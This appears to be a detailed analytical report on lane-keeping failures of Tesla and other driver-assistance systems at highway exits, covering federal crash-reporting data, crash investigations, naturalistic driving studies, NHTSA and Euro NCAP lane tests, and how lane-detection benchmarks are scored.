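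A fair comparison of crash rates needs miles driven on similar roads, in similar conditions and with similar cars, not just a mileage total. Owners use basic Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, whereas FSD also drives in cities. If owners switch from Autopilot to FSD, the combined crash rate could rise even if neither system has become worse.

Manufacturers are also hard to compare because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, while some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. If two brands each had 100 reportable crashes, and one company learned of 90 and the other of 30, the first brand would appear three times as dangerous. NHTSA warns of this effect, which must explain some of Tesla's 85 per cent share. Another likely reason is that Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else.

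When a driver intervenes in time to prevent a crash, the incident never appears in the data, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. Lambert's swerve at exit 217 would not have been reportable in the United States. In May 2026, NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses because reporting them would mean more work for companies. It relies on owner complaints and the press to learn about them. Only two of the 22 opposing-lane reports behind NHTSA's FSD investigation came through the order.

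The crash file therefore contains only errors that a driver did not correct in time and that had serious consequences. If better software makes fewer errors but less attentive drivers correct a smaller share of them, the number of reports may not change.

### Tesla's case for confidentiality

Tesla has told regulators that it would "suffer financial harm" if the redacted information became public, according to Electrek. Federal law protects confidential business information, and NHTSA keeps the redacted fields secret while its chief counsel decides whether to grant the company's request for confidentiality.

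Tesla's fear is plausible. If the software version involved in each crash were public, anybody could count crashes by version, and a widely used version would look bad because people drove more miles with it. But Tesla already gives owners the version numbers in its release notes, and other large manufacturers leave their crash descriptions readable.

Under the order, companies are supposed to bracket only the confidential words in a description. It seems unlikely that nearly every word in thousands of reports qualifies. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported keeping the order but objected to the three exemptions, because descriptions help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred.

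On 16 June 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, in a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Much of it concerns Tesla's own safety statistics, which leave out crashes if FSD was off for the last five seconds. The senators also made several criticisms of the federal data:

- NHTSA does not collect mileage or the number of cars in use.
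- Incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations and near misses, are missing.
- NHTSA accepts Tesla's redactions although it appears to have the power to reject them.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have sent the data to Tesla.

The first two criticisms are correct, and NHTSA had already confirmed them in its May notice. The agency described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could request mileage in a follow-up investigation. It requested mileage in its FSD investigation. This may be enough to find a defect, but the public still cannot check a company's safety claims.

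The senators asked why Tesla may hide "all details" of its crashes. This is an exaggeration, since Tesla can redact only three fields, but those fields contain most of what would explain a crash. NHTSA said in May that the law forbids it to release confidential information and that it would continue to review companies' redactions.

Crash data can be lost, but Tesla reported having data from the Vinemont car even though it burned. The order also requires a company to report a crash it learns of by other means, but only if someone knows or alleges that the system was on.

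The senators asked for written answers by 6 July. It is unclear whether NHTSA sent any. Tesla's reports on the fatal crashes later that month had the same three fields redacted.

### What an NTSB inquiry adds

The same week, a crash in Katy, near Houston, was examined much more closely. This is the Texas crash mentioned earlier, in which the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down but told police that the car was on Autopilot. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 was driving along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside.

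Less than four weeks later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gave the first findings. The driver was using FSD and had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. Investigators had data from the car and footage from a security camera, and established that the road was dry and the weather clear.

Under the Standing General Order, this crash also counts as one with driver assistance engaged. In the public fields, it would resemble the Pattonsburg crash, because in both a Tesla left the road at over 70 mph and someone died. The pedal data show that the driver's action was central to this crash. There is no evidence that the drivers at Vineland, Pattonsburg or Vinemont did the same, but the public reports would not reveal it if they had.

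The preliminary Katy findings do not establish why the driver pressed the pedal, for how long, or whether FSD would otherwise have made the turn. The NTSB intends to determine a probable cause, and Tesla and the county sheriff's office are parties to its investigation. Insurance Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026) reported that NHTSA has opened its own special crash investigation.

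Within days, without waiting for either agency, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy posted on X that the car had been going 73 mph and that the driver had overridden the system, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Electrek accuses Tesla of releasing details when they favour its software and sealing them otherwise. One case does not prove a pattern, but this one weakens Tesla's argument for confidentiality. Tesla revealed what the driver did with the pedals at Katy, and it is hard to see why the same fact would be a trade secret in another crash.

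A full inquiry also depends on what the car recorded. The NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), on the two Ford crashes, criticised the lack of any federal requirement to record data on partial automation. It also found that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes involving their own systems.

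## What road studies of production cars found about lane-keeping failures

Crash reports and owner complaints rarely include a record of what the car detected. Researchers can create one by fitting ordinary cars with their own equipment and driving until lane centering fails. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of these drives, published by a group at the University of South Florida. LKA stands for lane keeping assist, although the group mostly studied continuous lane centering.

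### Recording the car and the road together

From May 2024, three drivers rented 19 models at the airport in Tampa, Florida, and drove them for 323 hours, with lane centering on whenever it was safe. They chose routes with worn lines, sharp bends, merges and tunnels, and drove in heavy rain. Another 66 hours of recordings came from car owners around the world who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. Together the recordings cover 62 car models and 52 drivers.

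Each rental car had a device on the windscreen with a camera and a connection to the car's internal data network. Messages on this network include the steering angle, whether lane centering is on and, in some models, how clearly the car's own camera detects each lane line. Manufacturers do not publish most message formats, so the researchers decoded some by comparing the numbers with what the car was doing.

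The device ran openpilot's vision network on its own video to estimate the position of the lane lines, the curvature of the road and the car's place in its lane, but it did not steer the rental cars. This gave the researchers a second estimate to compare with the car's own. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then labelled the weather, light and paint in each scene. Its labels matched human labels more than 94 per cent of the time in a check of 2,000 images, though it tended to rate conditions as worse than people did.

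The rental fleet included Teslas, and the researchers decoded Tesla's steering and lane-detection messages. They do not say whether those cars were running Autopilot or FSD, and they do not report results for the Teslas separately.

### Perception, planning and control

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed more than 280 hours of these drives. They measured how far each car was from the middle of its lane:

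deviation = (*l* + *r*) / 2

Here *l* and *r* are the positions of the left and right lines relative to the middle of the car, and positions to the left are negative. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a centred car has *l* = −1.8 and *r* = 1.8, so the deviation is zero. If it moves 30 centimetres to the left, the lines are at −1.5 and 2.1, and the deviation is 0.3 metres.

The researchers classed an offset of more than 0.25 metres from the middle of the lane as an anomaly, and an offset of more than 0.65 metres, or any disengagement of the system, as a critical failure. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so at an offset of 0.65 metres its side is 0.2 metres from the line. On nearly straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the middle.

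Under this definition, a system that hands control back where the lines disappear scores worse than one that drifts by 60 centimetres without warning, even though handing back control may be the safest option. The measurement also relies on openpilot finding the right lines. At an exit where the visible lines are 7.2 metres apart, a car driving correctly 1.8 metres from the left line would register a deviation of 1.8 metres.

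The researchers sorted failures into perception, planning and control errors and described example drives for each. In one perception error, a car on pale pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left, almost out of its lane, as a large truck passed on that side. The driver took over. Spray, snow and glare caused similar problems. Where lines stopped at ramps and merges, some cars stayed on the correct path, while others lost the line or picked up a different one.

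In one planning failure, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 moved 0.4 metres to the left in a merge and later disengaged, although its own signals showed clear lane detection. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a road split. The researchers suspect that Ford's software follows the unchanged left line when the right one bends away. But the comparison covers only one drive through a merge and one through a split, which is too little to rank the two cars.

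It is also uncertain whether the Hyundai's mistake was a planning error, because the car's signal records how clearly it detected a line, not whether it was the right line. At Mountain View, Autopilot detected the two lines of a gore area with high confidence, so that error would also look like a planning error if judged by this signal alone.

The control example is clearer. On a sharp left bend, an Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide, which in a 3.6-metre lane puts its side about 35 centimetres over the line. Manufacturers limit how hard and how quickly the system may turn the wheel. The steering force a bend requires is roughly proportional to the sideways acceleration, *v*²/*R*, where *v* is the speed and *R* the radius. While a car enters a bend at constant speed, the force has to grow at a rate of

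*K* *v*³ × (change in 1/*R* per metre of road)

where *K* is a constant for the car. A car that enters the same bend 20 per cent faster must therefore build up steering force 73 per cent faster. If that exceeds the limit, the car runs wide even though it has detected every line.

### Faded lines, low contrast and bends

The failures most often involved faded lines, low contrast between paint and pavement, or sharp curves. Wang and colleagues reported that visibility problems accounted for more than 60 per cent of recorded disengagements in the full dataset. Faded lines were worse when combined with darkness, bad weather or a complicated road layout. When several problems coincided, cars often strayed by 0.8 metres or more.

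The 60 per cent figure does not measure risk, because the drivers went looking for bad roads. If 60 per cent of their driving had been in poor visibility, 60 per cent of disengagements would be expected there even if visibility had no effect. Wang and colleagues made a more informative comparison with normal driving. They trained two statistical models to predict from the road and the conditions whether a car would drive normally, deviate or disengage. Curvature and the state of the markings mattered most, followed by weather and light.

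The risk of deviation rose markedly on bends with a radius under 167 metres (curvature above 0.006 per metre). Main highway lanes seldom bend that sharply, but many exit ramps do. Lane-keeping was also less reliable above 60.7 mph (98 km/h).

The cars drifted towards the outside of bends, whereas skilled human drivers moved slightly towards the inside. For the sharpest part of each bend, the researchers fitted a straight line:

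deviation in metres = 0.214 − 8.327 × curvature

Curvature explained about two-thirds of the variation (*R*² = 0.673). If curvature is in units of one per metre, as elsewhere in the paper, a bend with a radius of 167 metres shifts the car by only five centimetres, less than the constant offset of 21 centimetres. That is hard to reconcile with an Ioniq 5 running wide by 1.2 metres. Either large drifts are rare exceptions or the formula uses a different unit, so the direction of the drift is better supported than its size.

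### Failures without a warning

Many cars show on the dashboard whether they detect the lane. A driver who relies on this display needs it to change when the car loses the lines. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, tested whether it does, using the difficult-driving part of the OpenLKA data. After discarding unusable recordings, they had about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of data from eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundais and one Honda, but none from Teslas.

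The researchers could not access the perception data from each car's own software, so they compared the car's display with openpilot's lane detection on the same road. A second counted as "silent" if the display showed the lane as detected while openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 50 per cent.

Openpilot can also be wrong, so the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use when several tests for a disease are all imperfect and nobody knows for certain who is ill. The method estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. The three tests here were the display, openpilot's confidence and whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds.

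By this estimate, the markings were hard to perceive in 13 per cent of seconds. The display reported the lane as lost in 47 per cent of those seconds (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 62). In every 1,000 seconds, it would therefore report a lost lane in about 61 of the 130 difficult seconds and about 139 of the 870 easy ones. Drivers would see more false warnings than true ones, which gives them a reason to ignore the display.

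In half of the cases where openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never showed a warning. In the other half, the warning usually appeared immediately, so a driver who has seen no warning by the time the lines become hard to make out is unlikely to see one later.

| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult seconds that the display reported | 46% | 44% | 79% |
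| Low-confidence periods with no warning | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 271 | 209 | 37 |
| Time with the lane shown as lost, clear lines | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| Time with the lane shown as lost, faded lines | 21% | 23% | 9% |

The Honda figures suggest that more complete warnings are possible, but they do not establish that Honda's cameras are better, because they come from a single model and 80 one-minute clips on different roads. The Toyotas showed the lane as lost for less of the time on faded lines than on clear ones. They lost both kinds of line about equally often but appeared to recover faded ones faster.

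The model of car predicted the display better than the road did. A statistical model given only the car model distinguished "lost" seconds from "detected" ones 73 per cent of the time. Adding data on paint, light, traffic, speed and curvature raised this to only 80 per cent.

In 78 per cent of silent seconds the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn at low speed. In the remaining 48 seconds per hour, the car was steering without a warning. Over the next three seconds, its sideways position had a median standard deviation of 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 when openpilot also detected the lane. Differences in speed, bends and car model explained part of that gap. After adjusting for them, Yang and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation was 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 per cent, higher. The car's sideways position varied by more than half a metre in 46 per cent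 of these three-second periods, compared with 6 per cent when openpilot also detected the lane.

Some of this movement may be measurement noise, because the researchers took the car's position from openpilot's estimates of the lane lines, which are noisier when its confidence is low. They point out that the gap was just as large on clear lines and in daylight, but openpilot's confidence was low in those seconds too, so this only partly addresses the concern. As the researchers suggest, precise satellite positioning and a detailed lane map would settle the question. The results are also limited evidence about highway exits, since only 55 of the 500 silent seconds in which the driver wasn't steering were on highways.

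### What takeovers can reveal

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) extended the recordings to the moments when drivers take control. They collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 23 makes. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system disengages to ten seconds after. About two-thirds of the clips show factory systems, and the rest show openpilot. The main results combine all makes.

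In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The disengagement time in a log therefore does not reliably show when the driver noticed a problem. In the Houston Cybertruck crash, for example, the driver may have begun to react more than four seconds before impact.

The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This figure cannot be applied to swerves at exits, because the cases concern braking and the researchers left out takeovers before a deliberate turn or lane change.

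Yang, McKerral and colleagues studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, and found that takeovers by braking at normal highway speed often came before an exit. Basic Autopilot does not take exits, so many of these drivers were probably leaving the highway. Counting every takeover near a ramp as a software error will therefore overstate how often the software fails.

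### Three Model 3s on a test track

Two older studies covered only Teslas. In March 2020, Bauchwitz and Cummings tested three 2018 Model 3s for Duke University and reported the results in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020). They picked the cars at random from a car-sharing service, and one person drove all of them. Most of the tests used Autopilot, and the cars still had radar.

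One track test used a solid yellow line that led from the right-hand lane into the middle one. The old dashed white lines were still visible, and seven traffic cones blocked the old lane. A car approaching at 25 mph encountered contradictory markings, as it might at roadworks or a badly marked exit. In another track test, the lane lines ended just before two sharp bends.

| Test | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
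|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-free stretches that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Lane shift: runs in which the car avoided all the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs with an alert | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Bends without lines: runs that ended in a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On the highway, Car 2 bounced from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. All three cars got through the bends without lane lines every time, although these looked like the hardest test. The alerts were much less consistent. According to Tesla's documentation, the driver should get an alert within 0.4 seconds of the lane lines disappearing. In 10 of the 30 runs, the first alert came about 380 metres into the bends, after about 24 seconds. Car 2 had five of these late alerts and also the five earliest, at the same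 speed on the same track.

A separate test with Autopilot off used the emergency function that should steer a drifting car back into its lane. In half of the runs, the car neither steered nor sounded an alarm.

Bauchwitz and Cummings concluded that the cars' computer vision was extremely variable. They suspected that sunlight contributed, but the statistical link with brightness was weak. A fault in Car 2 would explain much of the variation. That car had received a software update the evening before testing began, and its owner had noticed similar problems after fast charging. Its ten failures are better evidence about that car than about the Model 3 in general. Even so, the tests show that one owner's good record at a difficult spot does not guarantee that another car of the same model will handle it.

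### Owners describe the middle path

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users about when they or the car switched the system off. All of them had Autopilot, and 82 per cent also had FSD Beta.

One owner who drove across the United States found that some states paint a dotted line across the opening of an exit lane and others do not. Without the line, the car treated the lane as very wide and "might center itself between the old lane and the new exit lane". Where the two lanes separated, it chose between them late and abruptly. The centering matches the wrong middle path at the example exit. The owner does not say which system was on.

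Other owners described different problems in similar places. One said the car took a freeway exit it should have passed. Another always switched the system off before exits because it moved into exit lanes so sharply. A third avoided Autopilot at one freeway corner because they thought the map was wrong there.

The participants described events from memory, mostly involving software that Tesla has since replaced. The researchers found them through Tesla forums and social media, and the interviews cannot show how often such events happened. The account of the missing dotted line is still valuable because it links the error to a marking that an investigator could check.

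### How far the results apply to FSD

None of these studies tested the current version of FSD.

| Study | Teslas included | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, OpenLKA | Some of the rental cars | Factory lane centering; Tesla system not named |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Lane-detection display |
| Wang and Zhou | Not reported separately | Factory systems and openpilot |
| Bauchwitz and Cummings | Three 2018 Model 3s | Autopilot; emergency lane departure steering |
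| Nordhoff and De Winter | All | Autopilot and FSD Beta |

Poor markings probably affect FSD to some degree too, since worn lines are harder for any camera to detect. Results from openpilot are suggestive because its vision network, like FSD's, is end-to-end. Its confidence was low in 8 per cent of seconds on clear lines, 13 per cent on faded lines and 18 per cent on low-contrast ones. After adjustment for other conditions, though, these differences could be due to chance. FSD also has more cameras and map data, so the effect on it may be smaller.

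The 167-metre radius, the 98 km/h threshold and the outward drift should not be assumed to apply to FSD, because they come from other software and from the steering limits of other cars. FSD learns from human drivers, who do not drift outwards in the same way. Wang and colleagues say that FSD already adjusts its steering in bends, but they give no measurements.

Lane centering also does not follow a route, so these studies cannot show how often a car takes the wrong branch at a fork or turns too late for an exit, as Lambert's did in Quebec. Disengagement counts would also mean something different for FSD, because simpler systems often disengage where the lines end, while FSD is designed to keep driving. FSD could therefore disengage less often and still take more wrong paths.

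### What road agencies can do with markings

The cheapest remedy for the middle path is a dotted line across the opening of each exit, which gives the car a right-hand edge to follow and also helps human drivers. On pale concrete, a dark border around white paint would add the missing contrast. Wang and colleagues recommend durable, reflective, high-contrast markings and regular repainting, especially on rural roads, where lines often wear away unnoticed.

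Agencies could also use data from cars to decide where to paint first. Yang and colleagues advise them to record how long a car loses the lines as well as how often. The Hyundais' typical outage lasted 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 390 metres in 14 seconds, enough to pass an entire exit.

Lane markings alone cannot keep a car in its lane on a bend if the steering cannot keep up. Based on the formula for steering force, a more gradual entry to the curve or a lower speed should help. The rate at which the force must change depends on the cube of the speed, so slowing from 100 to 80 km/h cuts that rate by almost half.

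Worn lines often occur with sharp bends, poor lighting and old pavement, so the number of errors that repainting would prevent is unknown. An agency could find out by having the same cars, with the same software, drive past a group of exits before and after it repaints half of them. If errors fell only at the repainted exits, worn paint would be part of the cause. At exit 217 in Quebec, the paint was already fresh, so new lines would not have helped.

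The order in which crews repaint lines also matters. At Mountain View, the worn line at the edge of the lane was next to clearer lines around the gore area. Repainting only the gore lines could make the wrong path easier to detect than the right one.

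## What standard lane tests and image benchmarks measure

On 7 May 2026, NHTSA announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass its new driver-assistance tests. The result applies to 2026 Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. One of the four new tests covers lane keeping assistance. Shepardson pointed out that the agency was also investigating FSD.

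The good result is consistent with the investigation because NHTSA's announcement is not about FSD or Autopilot. A car can correct its driver's drift perfectly and still take the wrong side of a fork when FSD is driving. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA's new ADAS tests* praises the result but notes in its headline that the tests cover "the basics".

### Fifty drifts on a straight road

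The tests are part of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which informs car buyers about safety. The *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* sets out the lane test. The car travels at 72.4 km/h (45 mph) and follows a very gentle curve towards a straight line, approaching it at a sideways speed of 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. The line is solid white, dashed yellow or a row of raised markers. Some runs have a line on each side, to check that the correction does not send the car over the opposite line.

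The test uses three single lines and two pairs of lines. The car approaches each single line and each pair from two directions and at five sideways speeds, which makes 50 runs. It does each run once and must pass them all.

To pass, the car must cross the line by no more than 0.3 metres. It must also show a visual warning at some point between 0.75 metres before the line and 0.3 metres past it. At the fastest drift speed, the car crosses that zone in 1.75 seconds. A car that warns or steers too early also fails, which discourages manufacturers from building systems that repeatedly warn drivers who are still well inside their lane.

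None of the 50 runs includes an exit, a fork or worn paint. NHTSA plans to add higher speeds, bends or road edges, but not before late 2030, and the planned additions do not include exits.

Passing a single run per condition is also limited evidence that a system is reliable. A system that failed 2 per cent of such runs at random would still pass all 50 about 36 per cent of the time. In the older lane departure warning test described by NHTSA (2013), the laboratory repeated each condition until it had five valid runs. Repeating runs helps to show whether a car performs inconsistently, but it cannot reveal differences between cars of the same model. In Duke University's lane-shift test, one of the three Model 3s failed every run, and a laboratory that tested only one of the cars would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

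The Model Y's pass suggests that Tesla has improved its emergency lane function since the Duke tests of 2020, although the cars and the tests were different.

### Why a drift test misses the middle path

At the example exit, a car that centres itself between the two visible lines moves sideways at 0.45 metres per second, which is within the range of NHTSA's test. But lane keeping assistance would probably not react, because the car gets farther from both lines as it nears the gore area.

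The Mountain View crash resembles the test more closely because the car crossed the line at the edge of its lane, but that line was worn. If Lambert's car at exit 217 turned at 5 degrees to the road, it moved sideways more than four times as fast as the fastest drift in the test.

The test also differs in the source of the error, because the software is correcting a car that has drifted, while at an exit FSD itself may be steering the car the wrong way. NHTSA's result does not establish whether Tesla's emergency function would override FSD in that situation.

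### Euro NCAP's lane tests

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe with stars, tests emergency lane support and lane centering separately. Both are consumer tests, and legal approval of FSD in Europe follows other rules.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires laboratories to switch lane centering off for the emergency tests. In the main test without other traffic, the car travels at 50 to 100 km/h and drifts sideways towards a grass or gravel edge at up to 0.7 metres per second. A front wheel may go at most 0.1 metres over the edge, a stricter limit than NHTSA's 0.3 metres. Other tests add an oncoming or overtaking car or motorcycle, and the tested car passes these tests if it avoids a collision.

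The manufacturer predicts whether its car will pass at each combination of speeds. For each type of test, the laboratory then checks three randomly chosen combinations from the standard range and two from a harder one. If a tenth of the predicted passes were wrong, three random checks would find none of them about 73 per cent of the time. Because of the risk of damage, laboratories normally drive no faster than 80 km/h in the road-edge test. For higher speeds, which matter most on highways, the manufacturer supplies simulations or data from its own track, although Euro NCAP can check them.

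Euro NCAP's test track is dry and free of large cracks, and cars do not face direct sun in daylight tests. Euro NCAP deals with harder conditions mostly by asking manufacturers for data from real roads. The data cover four categories: lane boundaries of different types, colours and widths; bad weather; darkness; and glare. Together these earn half a point out of five in the road-edge test, so varied lane boundaries are worth an eighth of a point, or 2.5 per cent of the test's total.

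In 2023, Euro NCAP accused a few carmakers of tuning their lane-keeping systems to its tests rather than to real roads (Newton, 2023, *“Rotten apple” car brands blamed for poor lane keeping systems*). Manufacturers could tune a system to an exit test in the same way if every laboratory painted the exit the same way.

The lane-centering test is more relevant to FSD because the car steers itself. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), the car drives through an S-bend at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. The first bend has a radius of 787 metres and the second 374 metres. At 130 km/h, the second bend requires a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s², almost five times as much as at 60 km/h, though the car may slow down by itself. At each speed, a car scores full marks if it stays in its lane, and half marks if it crosses a line in or after the second bend and then steers back.

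Driving in a lane that has clear lines throughout and leads to only one place is a good test of steering control, because the software does not have to decide which line to follow or which branch to take.

| | NHTSA lane keeping | Euro NCAP road edge | Euro NCAP S-bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car must do | Correct a drift | Correct a drift | Steer continuously |
| Speed | 72.4 km/h | 50 to 100 km/h | 60 to 130 km/h |
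| Road | Straight lines | Grass or gravel edge | Two bends, fully marked |
| Furthest the car may go | 0.3 m over the line | 0.1 m over the edge | Not over the line, for full marks |
| Exit or fork | No | No | No |

### What an assisted-driving grade combines

Euro NCAP also grades whole assistance systems, separately from its star ratings. A car can earn up to 100 points each for how well it assists the driver, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and its safety backup. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds the safety backup score to the lower of the other two. A car with 90 points for assistance, 60 for engagement and 85 for backup therefore gets 145 out of 200, which earns the grade "good".

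Taking the lower score is sensible, because a capable system needs a driver who keeps watching. But steering counts for only 30 of the 100 assistance points, and 24 of those are for the S-bend. A car that scored nothing for steering could still total 170 points, enough for "very good".

The system's name is worth up to ten engagement points, more than the six available for the S-bend test at one speed. A name containing "assist" gets all ten, while one that suggests more automation than the car has, such as by including "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive", gets none. "Full Self-Driving" would have scored zero, and the new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, should score ten.

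The backup score includes a test that is particularly relevant to a car that relies on cameras. The laboratory covers each sensor, and also half of each camera's view, to check whether the system switches off and tells the driver why. This tests whether the software detects a blocked camera, not whether it correctly interprets a clear view.

Euro NCAP has graded the Tesla Model S "moderate" and the Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 "good", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The grade is a weak measure of lane errors, because a car can lose points for its driver monitoring or the name of its assistance system and still steer well.

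### How researchers score lane detection

Before software gets anywhere near a test track, researchers usually test lane detection on photographs. People mark the lane lines in thousands of road images, and a program compares the model's lines with theirs. There are three basic measures:

- Precision is the number of correct detections divided by all detections.
- Recall is the number of correct detections divided by all real lines.
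- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A model that detects every real line but also reports an equal number of false ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

These measures depend on what counts as a correct detection. The evaluation program for CULane, a widely used set of road images from Beijing, draws each line as a strip 30 pixels wide. It then divides the area where the detected and real strips overlap by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if the result is above 0.5.

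For two parallel strips that are *d* pixels apart, the overlap is

(30 − *d*) / (30 + *d*)

which reaches 0.5 at *d* = 10. A line can therefore be almost 10 pixels off along its whole length and count as fully correct. The distance on the road depends on how far ahead the line is. If a 3.6-metre lane is 360 pixels wide in the image at a distance of 10 metres, it is 72 pixels wide at 50 metres. Ten pixels are then 10 centimetres near the car and half a metre further ahead.

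A detection can also follow the real line at first, leave it completely for almost a third of its length, and still count as correct. If the two strips have the same length and coincide over a share *p* of it, the overlap is *p* / (2 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 whenever *p* is more than two-thirds. At an exit, a model could follow the highway's edge line up to the opening and then continue along the ramp. Because distant road takes up little of the image, the wrong part is likely to be well under a third of the detected line.

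### A score of 0.95 that fails at every exit

Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 lane lines. A model detects 950 of them and also marks 50 lines that don't exist. Of its 1,000 detections, 950 are correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95.

Now suppose that the 50 lines the model misses are the only ones at exits. Its recall is then 100 per cent on ordinary road and zero at exits, which makes it useless there. Another model could miss 50 lines scattered over the whole set, find most of the ones at exits, and have the same F1 of 0.95.

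Scattered misses do little harm on the road because the camera soon takes another picture. If the model had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a line in each frame, the chance of it missing the line in 20 frames in a row (one second at 20 frames per second) would be about one in 10²⁶. But if the model cannot recognise a particular kind of exit, it may miss the line in all 20.

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate score for exits. CULane has categories such as night, glare, curves and crossroads, but none for exits. Someone would have to collect and label enough exits for a reliable score. On a test of only 50 exit lines, a model that misses 2 per cent of such lines on average would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time, while one that misses 10 per cent would do so about once in 200 attempts.

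### Scoring the connections between lanes

Newer benchmarks such as OpenLane-V2, published in 2023, also score lane graphs, because even perfect line detection does not show where a lane leads. To produce a lane graph, a model has to detect the centrelines and predict which lane continues into which.

At the example exit, a model might find all three centrelines but only one of the two connections, the one to the ramp. Its F1 for centrelines would be 1, but its recall for connections would be 0.5. A car using that graph would have no way to stay on the highway, yet the missing connection would not affect the score on a benchmark that scored only centrelines.

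A connection score would still give a missing branch at a quiet car park the same weight as one at a highway exit. It also doesn't show how the mistake would affect the car's driving. This is harder to determine with current FSD because its network can steer without producing a lane graph.

### From image scores to simulated driving

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, tested whether better scores on image benchmarks lead to better driving. They connected each of four lane-detection models to openpilot's steering controller. A simulated Toyota drove through 100 one-second clips recorded on real roads. As the car moved, the simulation altered the camera images to match its new position. For each clip, they measured the car's greatest distance from the middle of its lane.

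The image scores followed the rules of TuSimple, another benchmark. A point along a line counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the real line, and the whole line counts as correct if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct.

| Model | F1, normal road | Deviation, normal road | F1, altered road | Deviation, altered road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
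| UltraFast | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| LaneATT | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |

On normal roads, F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, but the cars' deviations differed by only three centimetres. PolyLaneNet had by far the lowest F1 but drove about as well as the others. On altered roads, it again had the lowest F1, yet its car stayed closest to the middle of the lane.

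Lane centering steers the car toward the midpoint between the two lane lines, which helps explain this. If a model places both lines 30 centimetres too far out, both may count as wrong in the image, but the midpoint is still the middle of the lane. If it misplaces only the right line by 30 centimetres, the car moves 15 centimetres to the side. PolyLaneNet fits smooth curves that tend to run parallel to the real lines, so its errors are often harmless to steering.

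Sato and Chen also object that the benchmark counts every line equally. A car that misses the left line of the neighbouring lane can usually carry on, but if it misses the left line of its own lane and detects the neighbouring lane's, it may mistake the two lanes for one and steer left. At Mountain View, Autopilot apparently missed a line of its own lane.

Scores also depend heavily on the threshold. When Sato and Chen allowed only 5 pixels of error and required 90 per cent of the points to be correct, SCNN's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.03, and UltraFast had the highest score, 0.10.

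Their statistical argument is less convincing. For each model, they compared image scores and deviations clip by clip and found correlations between −0.55 and −0.65 on normal roads. They concluded that improving the scores may have made driving worse. But a larger deviation means worse driving, so a negative correlation would normally mean that the car drove better in clips with better scores. Unless they reversed the sign of the deviation, this result supports the benchmark on normal roads. On altered roads, the correlations were mostly close to zero. The comparison between models is better evidence for their view, though it includes only four models.

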